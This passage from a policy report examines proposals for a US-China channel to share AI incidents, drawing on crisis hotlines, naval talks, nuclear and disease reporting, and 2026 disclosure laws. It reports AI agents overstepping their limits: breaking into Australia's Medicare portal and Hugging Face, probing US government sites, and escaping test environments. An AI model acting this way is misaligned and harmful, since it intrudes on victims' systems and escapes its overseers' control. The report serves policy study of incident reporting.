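The third explanation is that Chinese officials don't want to say anything until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. Information and orders flow mainly downwards in the Chinese system, and a junior official who speaks to a foreign government risks an accusation of being under foreign influence.

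All three explanations fit both the refusals and the call China took in 2020. Beijing had nothing to gain from uncertainty about an American attack, and its leaders wanted to know whether one was coming badly enough to let a general answer. Six cases are too few to tell which explanation matters most, but the answer affects what the two governments should build. Better equipment could help if the problem is rank, but it would do very little if Chinese leaders want Washington to worry.

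#### Text with a receipt

Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's suggestion of a line for text messages, with a way to confirm receipt without replying. A duty officer in Beijing could confirm a message had arrived without improvising an answer or committing the government to anything. China's leaders could then take their time to reply, and Washington would at least know they had the facts.

A receipt can also mean very little. In 2016 the Chinese ship confirmed receiving the American radio messages but kept the drone, which China returned five days later. Russia also confirmed receipt that year, then said nothing more until the election was over. But in both cases the sender wanted the other side to do something or stop doing it. A notice that an AI agent has escaped can be useful even if nobody replies, provided somebody passes it on to the technicians who can block the agent. A receipt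 system would fail if the leadership ordered staff not to open messages.

### The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement

The MMCA, which Godek and Elmgren take as the model for their AI dialogue, has lasted longer than any other military arrangement between the two countries. Officers usually hold a working group meeting in the spring, and another in the autumn alongside a more senior annual meeting. They discuss recent encounters between their ships and aircraft and how well crews have followed safety rules from 2014.

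The rules are weaker than those of 1972. They are voluntary and their terms are ambiguous, according to Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?*, written after a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* in 2018.

Unlike the American-Soviet reviews, these talks have stopped when relations soured. The two militaries held a special MMCA meeting in Guam to discuss the 2001 collision, but not until that September, five months after it happened. In December 2020, Chinese officers didn't attend a scheduled online session. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that China suspended the meetings after Pelosi's visit in August 2022, and that they didn't resume until April 2024.

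They have taken place twice a year since then. The latest was in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, at the same time as the Shenzhen summit. The officers reviewed how both sides had followed the rules that year and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

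The MMCA has survived partly because it requires so little. It doesn't settle whether American ships may operate near China, and Beijing uses the meetings to object to them. In its statement after the May 2026 meeting, China condemned "close-in reconnaissance and harassment", as quoted in Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026).

There is less evidence that the meetings make encounters safer. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. China had suspended the meetings for about half that time, so their absence may have contributed. But American officials reported an improvement soon after Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, months before the meetings resumed. This suggests orders from political leaders mattered more than conversations between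 officers.

An AI agreement modeled on the MMCA would suit reviews of past incidents but wouldn't help during an accident, because MMCA officers meet on scheduled dates and don't staff an emergency line.

#### Why the naval model might not fit China

Some American admirals have wanted to go further and offer China the same agreement the United States made with the Soviet Union. Pedrozo opposed this in 2012, partly because he thought it would treat China's navy as an equal. That objection is weaker now that China has more warships than the United States.

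His other objections have held up better. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to sail freely around the world, so they needed only to agree on how to pass each other safely. The United States and China disagree about whether American military ships may gather intelligence within 200 nautical miles of China's coast. Most of the Chinese vessels that harassed American ships between 2005 and 2009 were cargo ships, fishing boats or vessels belonging to civilian agencies, which an agreement between navies wouldn't cover.

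Only the second of these carries over easily to AI. Most frontier models belong to companies, so an agreement that covered only government systems would miss most accidents. But while China claims that American spy ships have no right to be in its waters, it doesn't claim that American companies have no right to train models, so it has less reason to think an AI channel would encourage American recklessness. It might come to think so if American companies kept releasing agents by accident and seemed to think a prompt apology was enough.

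### The cyber accord of 2015

When Xi visited Washington in September 2015, he and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying. They also promised to help investigate cybercrime, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline for problems with requests for help. The hotline opened in 2016.

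The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. The number of successful break-ins it counted fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

Most of that fall can't be due to the accord, because FireEye found that it began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two leaders met. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014. Xi was also fighting corruption and tightening control over the military's hackers, which would have reduced unauthorised theft. In the weeks before his visit, American officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect, which would lower FireEye's count but not the number of thefts.

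The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China was breaking the agreement, and in December prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a campaign that had continued into that year. The two countries had held the ministerial talks three times under Obama. The Trump administration replaced them with a new dialogue that covered cyber security, and held it once, in 2017.

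Kimmel calls the accord short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusts the other to judge what a hacker intended. The same problem would arise if an AI agreement banned deliberate attacks but excused accidents. A channel that only passes on facts avoids this problem unless one side questions whether the facts are complete.

### The quiet talks of 1955 to 1970

The United States and China kept one channel open for 15 years while they had no diplomatic relations. Their ambassadors met 136 times between August 1955 and February 1970, first in Geneva and from 1958 in Warsaw. Freeman and McFarland note that the talks have been described as little more than structured shouting matches, but are also credited with lowering the risk of war at several decisive moments.

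The talks produced only one formal agreement, in September 1955, on letting civilians go home. They were more valuable in June 1962, when China was massing troops opposite Taiwan because it feared an invasion by Chiang Kai-shek, the island's leader. The American ambassador in Warsaw privately told his Chinese counterpart that the United States wouldn't support an attack, and the crisis eased.

This resembles Milley's call in 2020. Both times, China feared an attack, and an American with authority privately told the Chinese that none was coming. Freeman and McFarland recommend similar low-profile meetings today, and a nonpolitical American coordinator who would keep the job when a new president took office.

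### What the working channels have in common

Shared danger is the factor most closely linked to whether rivals use a channel in an emergency. Johnson and Kosygin both feared a war between American and Soviet forces, and Chinese leaders accepted the reassurances of 1962 and 2020 because they feared an American attack. When Austin sought a call in 2023, the balloon had already been shot down, and Beijing had little to learn from him.

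**Low publicity** also helps. Nobody outside the two governments knew of the private assurances at the time, so accepting them didn't make Chinese leaders look weak. By contrast, Pelosi's visit and the balloon were on television around the world. Governments using an AI channel can't control publicity, because the victims of an accident may announce it first.

Routine contact and narrow scope seem to help a channel last, though they don't guarantee that anyone will use it in a crisis. The American-Soviet naval reviews had both and continued when relations were at their worst in the 1980s, but China suspended the MMCA, which also has both. One difference is that the Soviet navy gained prestige at home from dealing directly with the Americans. Godek and Elmgren also list practical or strategic value to both sides as a condition for survival. This is true but close to circular, because governments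 want to keep channels they value.

These features often occur together, and there are too few channels to separate their effects. Still, the features suggest that the staff of an AI channel would need work to do between emergencies and should avoid the subjects that have ended other talks.

### Which crisis an AI accident would resemble

An AI accident could resemble the events of 2020, 2023 or, most worryingly, 1999. That year the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which it said was an accident caused by an outdated map. Clinton called to apologise, but an apology could not undo the harm, and Jiang wouldn't speak to him for a week. Three Chinese journalists were dead, and crowds were attacking the American embassy in Beijing.

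If an American AI agent has broken into a Chinese hospital and is still running, officials in Beijing need to know whether this is an attack and how to stop the agent, just as Chinese officials in 2020 needed to know what Trump intended. They have a reason to read the message even if they don't want to talk. If the agent has already shut the hospital down, patients have died and the news is out, the case looks much more like Belgrade. Answering would then hurt Chinese leaders politically at home, and they would learn little that could still help.

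If a Chinese company's AI agent hacked an American hospital, Washington might learn of it first and demand an explanation. Beijing would be embarrassed, as it was over the 2023 balloon incident, and its past behaviour suggests that it would wait before responding. A channel might still help if Chinese officials could send a short technical notice without admitting fault, but none of the cases since 1999 shows China volunteering bad news about itself in a crisis.

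A channel for sharing AI incidents is most likely to work in the first few hours, before the public knows and while the information can still limit the damage. In past crises, American officials usually wanted to talk to someone senior, which was what Beijing was least willing to allow. A written warning to a technical office would require less of Beijing, though the two governments have not yet tried this during a serious crisis.

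## Whether companies and governments report their own failures

Two governments can share only the incidents they know about, and a government will usually learn of an accident from the company responsible or from the victim. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, Washington could not have warned Beijing during those 84 days unless it had learned of the incident some other way.

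### Reasons to stay silent

A company that admits an accident gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it and invites questions from regulators. It may lose customers to rivals that have had similar accidents and kept quiet. It may also have to reveal something about an unreleased model. Government officials may lose their jobs for reporting a leak or an outbreak, and the site may hold military secrets.

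Suppose a company loses *R* if it reports an accident and *C* if it is caught hiding it, and that somebody else would expose the accident with probability *e*. A company that cared only about these losses would report when *R* is less than *eC*. If *R* is 10 and *C* is 30, it would report only if it thought the chance of exposure was above one third. Protection for people who report lowers *R*, penalties for concealment raise *C*, and outsiders who look for accidents raise *e*.

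It is hard for one reporting system to protect those who report failures and also punish those responsible. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems try both to learn from accidents and to hold companies responsible, because people who expect a fine won't volunteer a report. A country that wants both may need two separate systems.

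### Aviation, nuclear power and disease

| System | Who reports, and to whom | Protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System, 1976 | Pilots, controllers and other staff, to NASA | NASA removes names; the regulator usually waives penalties for unintended violations | About two million reports |
| Nuclear operators' peer bodies INPO (1979) and WANO (1989) | Operators, to one another | Findings stay private | Nearly universal membership, but some serious failures missed |
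| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | Governments, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and countries at risk | None from blame | Large releases are hard to hide; governments have still denied smaller ones |
| International Health Regulations, revised 2005 | Governments, to the World Health Organization (WHO) | Limits on what the WHO publishes at first; little against travel bans | Earlier alerts, but important details still arrive late |

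The aviation system grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

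The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started collecting safety reports from pilots in 1975. Pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which can't punish them, took over the next year. NASA staff may phone a pilot for details before deleting anything that could identify him. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for an unintended violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots who have broken the rules in the previous five years.

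Two million reports show that aviation staff trust the system, but not how many crashes it has prevented, because better engines, simulators and warning devices have also made flying safer. The evidence is stronger that several reporting routes catch more incidents than a single route does. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different kinds of aviation worker. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the agency's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most of those reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

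AI companies could copy much of this for near misses, such as an agent that leaves its test environment but harms nobody. Anonymity would be harder to protect, because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. Even without a name, a report about an unusual model might identify the company that built it.

Nuclear operators also learned from an accident that a warning could have made less likely. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread what was happening in the reactor. They recovered, but staff at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania never heard about the incident. In March 1979 they made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. It sends engineers from other companies to inspect each plant and gives the plant a private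 grade. Chief executives see how their plants compare with others, and the industry's own insurer charges plants with better grades less.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended peer inspection abroad after Chernobyl. Its founders met in Moscow in 1989, and its members include Chinese operators. The political scientist Joseph Rees called American nuclear companies "hostages of each other", because a disaster at one plant could turn the public against them all.

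Private pressure has limits. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid at one spot. The same year, the Japanese company TEPCO admitted that it had falsified safety records for years while belonging to WANO. AI developers also have weaker reasons to help each other. American nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in separate areas, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers.

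#### Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not disclose the accident to the world until 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant and Sweden had asked for an explanation. Governments adopted the Early Notification Convention five months later, on 26 September.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to tell the IAEA and any country at risk "forthwith" about an accident that could send significant radiation across a border. The country must give the time and place, the likely cause and what it knows about the release. The United States and China are both parties. But the convention sets no penalty for failing to report, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

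In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists concluded that it most probably came from the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility. After an explosion at a Russian missile range killed at least five people in August 2019, several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data. The doses abroad were tiny, so the convention may not have required Russia to give notice in either case.

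Radiation makes *e* high because any country with a detector can find a large release. Victims of an intrusion by an AI agent have no equivalent detector. They may not notice the intrusion, and if they do, they may not know which company's model was responsible.

#### SARS and COVID-19

The first known patients with SARS, which killed 774 people worldwide, fell ill in China's Guangdong province in November 2002. China reported the outbreak to the WHO on 11 February 2003. The health regulations of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so the delay did not break them. Officials kept understating the number of cases in Beijing until an army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, contacted journalists in April. The government then dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor.

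Governments rewrote the regulations in 2005. A country now has 48 hours to assess a suspicious outbreak, and 24 hours after that to report one that might become an international emergency. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them within 24 hours, so a government can no longer stop the process just by staying silent.

China had built an online system through which hospitals could report unusual pneumonia directly to Beijing. The New York Times found a few months after the outbreak began that hospitals in Wuhan had instead reported cases through local health officials in December 2019. On 31 December, the WHO's office in China found a notice about the outbreak on the Wuhan health commission's website. The office asked the government for details on 1 January and got them on 3 January.

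Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but the genome became public only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without official permission. The government did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

The WHO heard about COVID-19 roughly a month after the first known cases, compared with nearly three months for SARS. The new rules and the extra sources of information probably helped. But Beijing's promise to report within a day was of little use while officials in Wuhan were keeping information from Beijing. An AI channel would have the same weakness if companies or provincial officials hid accidents from the government responsible for reporting them.

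Other countries can also discourage a government from reporting honestly. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. If the United States responded to China's first AI incident notice with sanctions, China might never send another.

#### Cyber threats

Companies in many industries also warn each other about hackers through sharing centres. American banks opened theirs in 1999. In 2015 Congress protected companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims over sharing such warnings, although it let the protection lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025.

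These centres work partly because a bank that reports a break-in is the victim. A company whose AI agent broke in has much more to lose by reporting it, so the centres' success is weak evidence that AI developers would report their own accidents.

### The nuclear laboratory exchange

The nearest precedent for regular contact between American and Chinese AI laboratories is the contact between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories. In the mid-1990s, scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began meeting colleagues from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's warheads. They worked on guarding and tracking nuclear material and on checking compliance with arms control agreements, but avoided weapon design.

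In 1998 the United States and China demonstrated equipment for protecting and counting nuclear material at an institute in Beijing. The exchange gave each side direct contact with the other's technical experts. It is harder to show that the exchange made China's weapons material safer, because the demonstration took place at a civilian site.

In 1999 a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing secrets about America's most advanced warheads. Los Alamos had already dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist whom investigators suspected of spying. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets, but never proved that he had passed any to China. He spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one count in 2000, and the judge apologised to him. The scandal ended the exchange between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories, even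 though the most serious alleged theft dated mainly from the 1980s, before the exchange began. The two governments later resumed some work on nuclear security and opened a training centre in Beijing in 2016.

American accusations that Chinese companies copy American models could end contact between AI laboratories in the same way. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends discussing topics less likely to reveal technology, such as methods of managing risk, thresholds for concern and the practical lessons of running a safety institute. But the nuclear scientists had also limited their topics, which may have kept secrets safe but didn't protect the exchange from a political scandal about something else.

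### How quickly companies disclosed AI incidents in 2026

| Incident and developer | Event | Developer learned of it | Victim or government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring | Date not public | Not public | Early September, by Reuters |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Not public | Not public | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Files shared on the open internet (OpenAI) | April | Not public | No victim reported | 16 September, by OpenAI |
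| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, by the Australian government |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face noticed first | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
| US government websites (OpenAI) | Summer | During a later review | In the weeks before 25 September | 25 September, by OpenAI and outside researchers |
| Test of Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | Not public | Not public | No outside victim | 7 August, by an American security firm |

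The Medicare case has the fullest public record because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and texts in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from them. OpenAI found the intrusion during a review of old training and test runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 of the 84 days to discover the intrusion, and then at least 29 to tell the government.

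OpenAI said it wanted to give agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister earlier in September and did not mention the matter.

OpenAI finally wrote to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the inbox attracted hoaxes and that staff checked it once a day. They saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Australia's signals intelligence agency heard about it on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute on 19 September. The government's nine-day delay, after OpenAI had reported the breach, would be a long one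 in an emergency.

The government also had reasons to keep quiet. A minister's staff worried that OpenAI would disclose the breach before they were ready. The security chief of the agency that ran the portal planned to ask the company to publish nothing unless both sides agreed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September in New York and called the way OpenAI had told the agency about it "unacceptable", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

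The Hugging Face attack became public much faster because the victim noticed it. Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI accepted responsibility. OpenAI's technical report dates the company's discovery to 20 July.

But OpenAI had earlier warnings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. These were near misses like those NASA collects from pilots. If OpenAI had reported them to an outside body, someone might have asked why the test was still running.

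#### How outsiders found incidents

Outsiders helped uncover some of these incidents. Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI, found traces on the open web of OpenAI agents' activity on American government sites and alerted the company, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026). It also reported an unsuccessful attempt to hack the Education Department. OpenAI said none of the incidents amounted to a breach, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Altman said the company hadn't disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked and was dealing with the most severe ones first.

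Reuters found that OpenAI officials knew about the German wiki but chose not to disclose it. The company later said it hadn't considered the episode a security incident. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had reported them. In the earlier calculation, outsiders like Transluce and Reuters raise *e*, which gives a company more reason to disclose an incident before others do.

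Volunteers also collect reports in public databases, of which the AI Incident Database is the best known. Wei and Heim think these databases are a good start but often lack the information needed to learn from an accident. Few developers contribute to them.

OpenAI's long list of incidents doesn't prove that it has more accidents than its rivals, because it reviewed billions of past runs and a company that looks less carefully will find fewer. This makes Chinese developers particularly hard to judge. The only Chinese case in the table comes from an American firm, Frontier Security, which announced that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a British government test environment. The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports that the model didn't try to enter other companies' websites, and that Moonshot had no immediate comment. Chinese companies may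 have had fewer accidents, looked for them less or kept them quiet.

#### OpenAI's new deadlines

On 16 September, six days after the email to Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a policy for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Employees can flag a case, and senior safety staff decide whether to publish it. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

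Cases that affect somebody outside the company go on a "slow track" with no fixed deadline, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as it can. There are good reasons not to publish a security flaw before the victim has fixed it, but they don't justify waiting to tell the victim privately, which was the main problem in Australia.

OpenAI hopes other developers will adopt similar standards. It is also working on ways for companies to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. A voluntary policy can speed up reports from companies that want to be open, but a company with something to hide can ignore it.

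### What the law requires

By July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted rules requiring reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. California and New York have since passed their own.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Serious incidents, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property | "Without undue delay"; from 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
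| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Illegal content | No fixed number of days | Government regulators |
| China's 2025 rules on cyber incidents | Incidents above a set level of severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other networks | Cyberspace regulators, sector authorities or police |
| California, since January 2026 | Listed "critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority if the danger is imminent |
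| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Incidents similar to those in California's law | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

These laws would miss many of the accidents that are most important to share through an incident channel. California's list includes stolen model weights or a loss of control, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare intrusion probably meets none of these conditions. An agent that enters a Chinese hospital's network wouldn't meet them either if the company stops it before it hurts a patient.

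The EU's definition is broader, but its rules apply to models that companies have placed on the European market. Constantin notes that they may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. China's deadlines for reporting cyber incidents are extremely short, but the duty to report seems to fall mainly on whoever runs the affected network. If a Chinese company's agent broke into the network of a hospital in Ohio, the company might have no clear duty to tell Beijing.

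The US government has less to rely on than California or the EU. Lee and Hedlin explain in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal rule specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord promising to find and fix safety problems, but it doesn't require them to notify a regulator and sets no reporting deadlines. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing a reporting system but has no power to impose one.

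### Sharing between companies

American developers already have a private way to share information about AI risks. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed to share three kinds of information. According to the Forum's slides for NIST, these are weaknesses in models that people could exploit, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An accident might reveal any of these, but companies don't have to tell each other about the accident itself. The Forum has no part in mandatory reporting to governments.

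Its slides warn governments against designing sharing systems that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. The worry is reasonable, because lawyers would advise silence if a quick message to a rival's security team set a deadline for reporting to a regulator. But sharing without that duty means several companies could know about a serious problem before any government does.

The slides also warn against deadlines that leave too little time for proper analysis, but the Medicare case shows the problems with waiting until the analysis is complete. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would avoid much of this conflict, and the EU's voluntary code already works this way.

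No Chinese company belongs to the Forum, and American export rules would complicate any similar arrangement with one. The rules cover unpublished technology as well as goods, and some Chinese developers, including Zhipu (also called Z.ai), are on a US government list of companies that need a licence to receive such technology. A list of the addresses a rogue agent used probably wouldn't count as technology, but an explanation of how its developer built it might. Officials could model an AI exemption on the controls on hacking tools, which already exempt technical information that people share to fix a flaw or respond to a cyber incident.

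Competition law is less of an obstacle to sharing warnings. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that exchanging information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Companies would run a much greater risk if they discussed when to release their next models.

Chinese rules also limit what companies can report abroad. Since 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their own software to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and they may not give details of unpublished flaws to foreigners other than the product's maker. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used software tool, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well. A Chinese AI developer would have this penalty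 in mind when deciding whether to warn an American company.

American companies have their own reason for caution, because sending Beijing the details of an unrepaired flaw could help Chinese hackers. Researchers at the Atlantic Council found in 2023 that China's industry ministry shares reported software flaws with bodies linked to Chinese intelligence.

### What to build at home, and whether to wait

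Triolo told VOA that domestic reporting rules should come first. The record of 2026 suggests they should cover unauthorised access to other people's computers, even if nobody gets hurt. They should also require a short first notice, within a day or two, to an office staffed around the clock. Near misses could go to a separate body that can't punish anyone, as in aviation.

Lee and Hedlin also want the United States to publish binding rules for testing frontier models and to set standards for outside auditors, whom the companies would neither choose nor pay directly. The federal testing centre, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), has an annual budget of only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

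In China, regulators can already order a company to hand over information, but several ministries share responsibility for AI and some lack the expertise to understand what they receive. Many of the best technical people work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's models or logs. Lee and Hedlin propose that the Cyberspace Administration decide what companies must report and that technical bodies develop the tests. They also suggest a broad review like the one they say the Super Intelligence Force is carrying out in the United States.

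Elmgren and Koh would start the channel before these reforms, because they think AI risks are growing too quickly to wait for a mature system and that the channel would cost little to set up. They accept that a government that knows little about its own companies could confuse or mislead the other, and they want both countries to improve domestic reporting.

They are probably right about the order. The two governments could already use a channel for incidents that a victim or outside researcher has exposed, such as the Hugging Face attack. The greater danger, as in the Chengdu example, is that Washington would be silent because it hadn't heard from the company, and Beijing would misread that silence. The governments could reduce that danger by telling each other which companies must report to them, how soon and about what. At first the United States would have little to list, since no federal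 rule requires such reports. New York's law covers only that state and will take effect more than a year after the governor signed it.

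## Whether a small channel leads to a larger agreement

Someone who wants a treaty could see the incident channel as a first step towards one, or as a way for governments to avoid one.

Running a channel could help lead to a treaty, because it involves some of the same work as negotiating one. Before officials can decide which incidents to report, they have to agree on what counts as a loss of control, and a treaty would need the same definition. They would also get to know the people they might later negotiate with, and see evidence of danger that now stays inside companies. The Center for American Progress quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks "a huge way to influence China is just to honestly show what we're observing". The think tank wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions from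 the Chinese side. In the earlier payoff example, such evidence could lower the score that a government expects from racing alone.

But leaders also need something to announce after a summit, and a hotline requires them to give up much less than a limit would. People alarmed by an accident may then assume that the two governments have the problem under control, and companies can cite the channel when legislators propose stricter rules. Jeffrey Prescott makes a similar complaint in an article for the Carnegie Endowment on Trump's summit with Xi, writing that Washington, Beijing and the AI industry "collectively chose ceremony over action".

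Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen give this worry some support. According to The Straits Times, he counted the unwritten understanding on military AI among the major achievements of Trump's trip and said it had "nothing to do with competition". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his department had helped write that week's rule restricting China's access to chips.

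Advocates of a modest start disagree about whether it should lead to a larger agreement. Sheehan thinks it could lay a more solid foundation than talks that begin with unrealistic goals. MacCarthy and Schonander don't want the two governments to aim for a binding treaty "or even shared norms". Gilad Abiri suggests an intermediate step in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin. He thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

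### What followed earlier small steps

Diplomats have long hoped that small agreements would lead to larger ones. On the day the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline, Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward" in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* and hoped that broader measures would follow. A treaty followed within weeks, but that doesn't show that the hotline helped produce it, because a single crisis or a change of leader can produce both a small agreement and a large one.

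| Small step | Later limit | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline, June 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 46 days |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, May 1972 | SALT I, May 1972 | 1 day |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, March 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 30 months |
| Notices of military exercises, agreed at Helsinki in 1975 and extended at Stockholm in 1986 | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, November 1990 | 15 years from Helsinki, 4 from Stockholm |
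| US-China maritime talks, 1998 | None | 28 years so far |

#### The hotline and the naval agreement

The hotline opened on 30 August 1963, more than three weeks after the three governments signed the test ban, so messages sent over it can't have helped the negotiators. The Cuban missile crisis is a better explanation for both agreements. The Arms Control Association calls it "no coincidence" that the hotline agreement came a few months after the crisis. At most, the hotline talks showed the United States and the Soviet Union that the other side was willing to sign an agreement.

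The idea of a hotline came out of plans for a much larger treaty. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that in 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both included rapid communication between leaders in their draft treaties on general disarmament. The Soviet Union would not separate it from the rest of its plan. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States proposed a set of smaller measures that the governments could adopt one at a time, including a hotline.

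The naval agreement can't have started the SALT talks either, because those began in November 1969, almost two years before the navies first met to negotiate. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted better relations and results for their summit. Here too, the larger negotiation helped produce smaller agreements. The SALT delegations set up one group to discuss nuclear accidents and another to improve the hotline, and the governments signed agreements on both in September 1971, eight months before they signed SALT I.

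Supporters of a treaty can take some encouragement from this history. Even if their drafts fail, officials may later adopt parts of them.

#### Ozone

The ozone agreements are the best evidence that a small step can lead to a larger one. The Vienna Convention required countries to cooperate on research and exchange information, but it did not limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments that wanted limits failed to get them into the text, but they got a resolution that started talks on limits and called for a conference to adopt them, if possible in 1987. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1999.

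Other events pushed governments towards limits. Two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it would support international limits. A lawsuit was also forcing the American government to decide whether to regulate the chemicals at home. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down the ozone hole's effect on the talks, because scientists had not yet proved what caused the hole.

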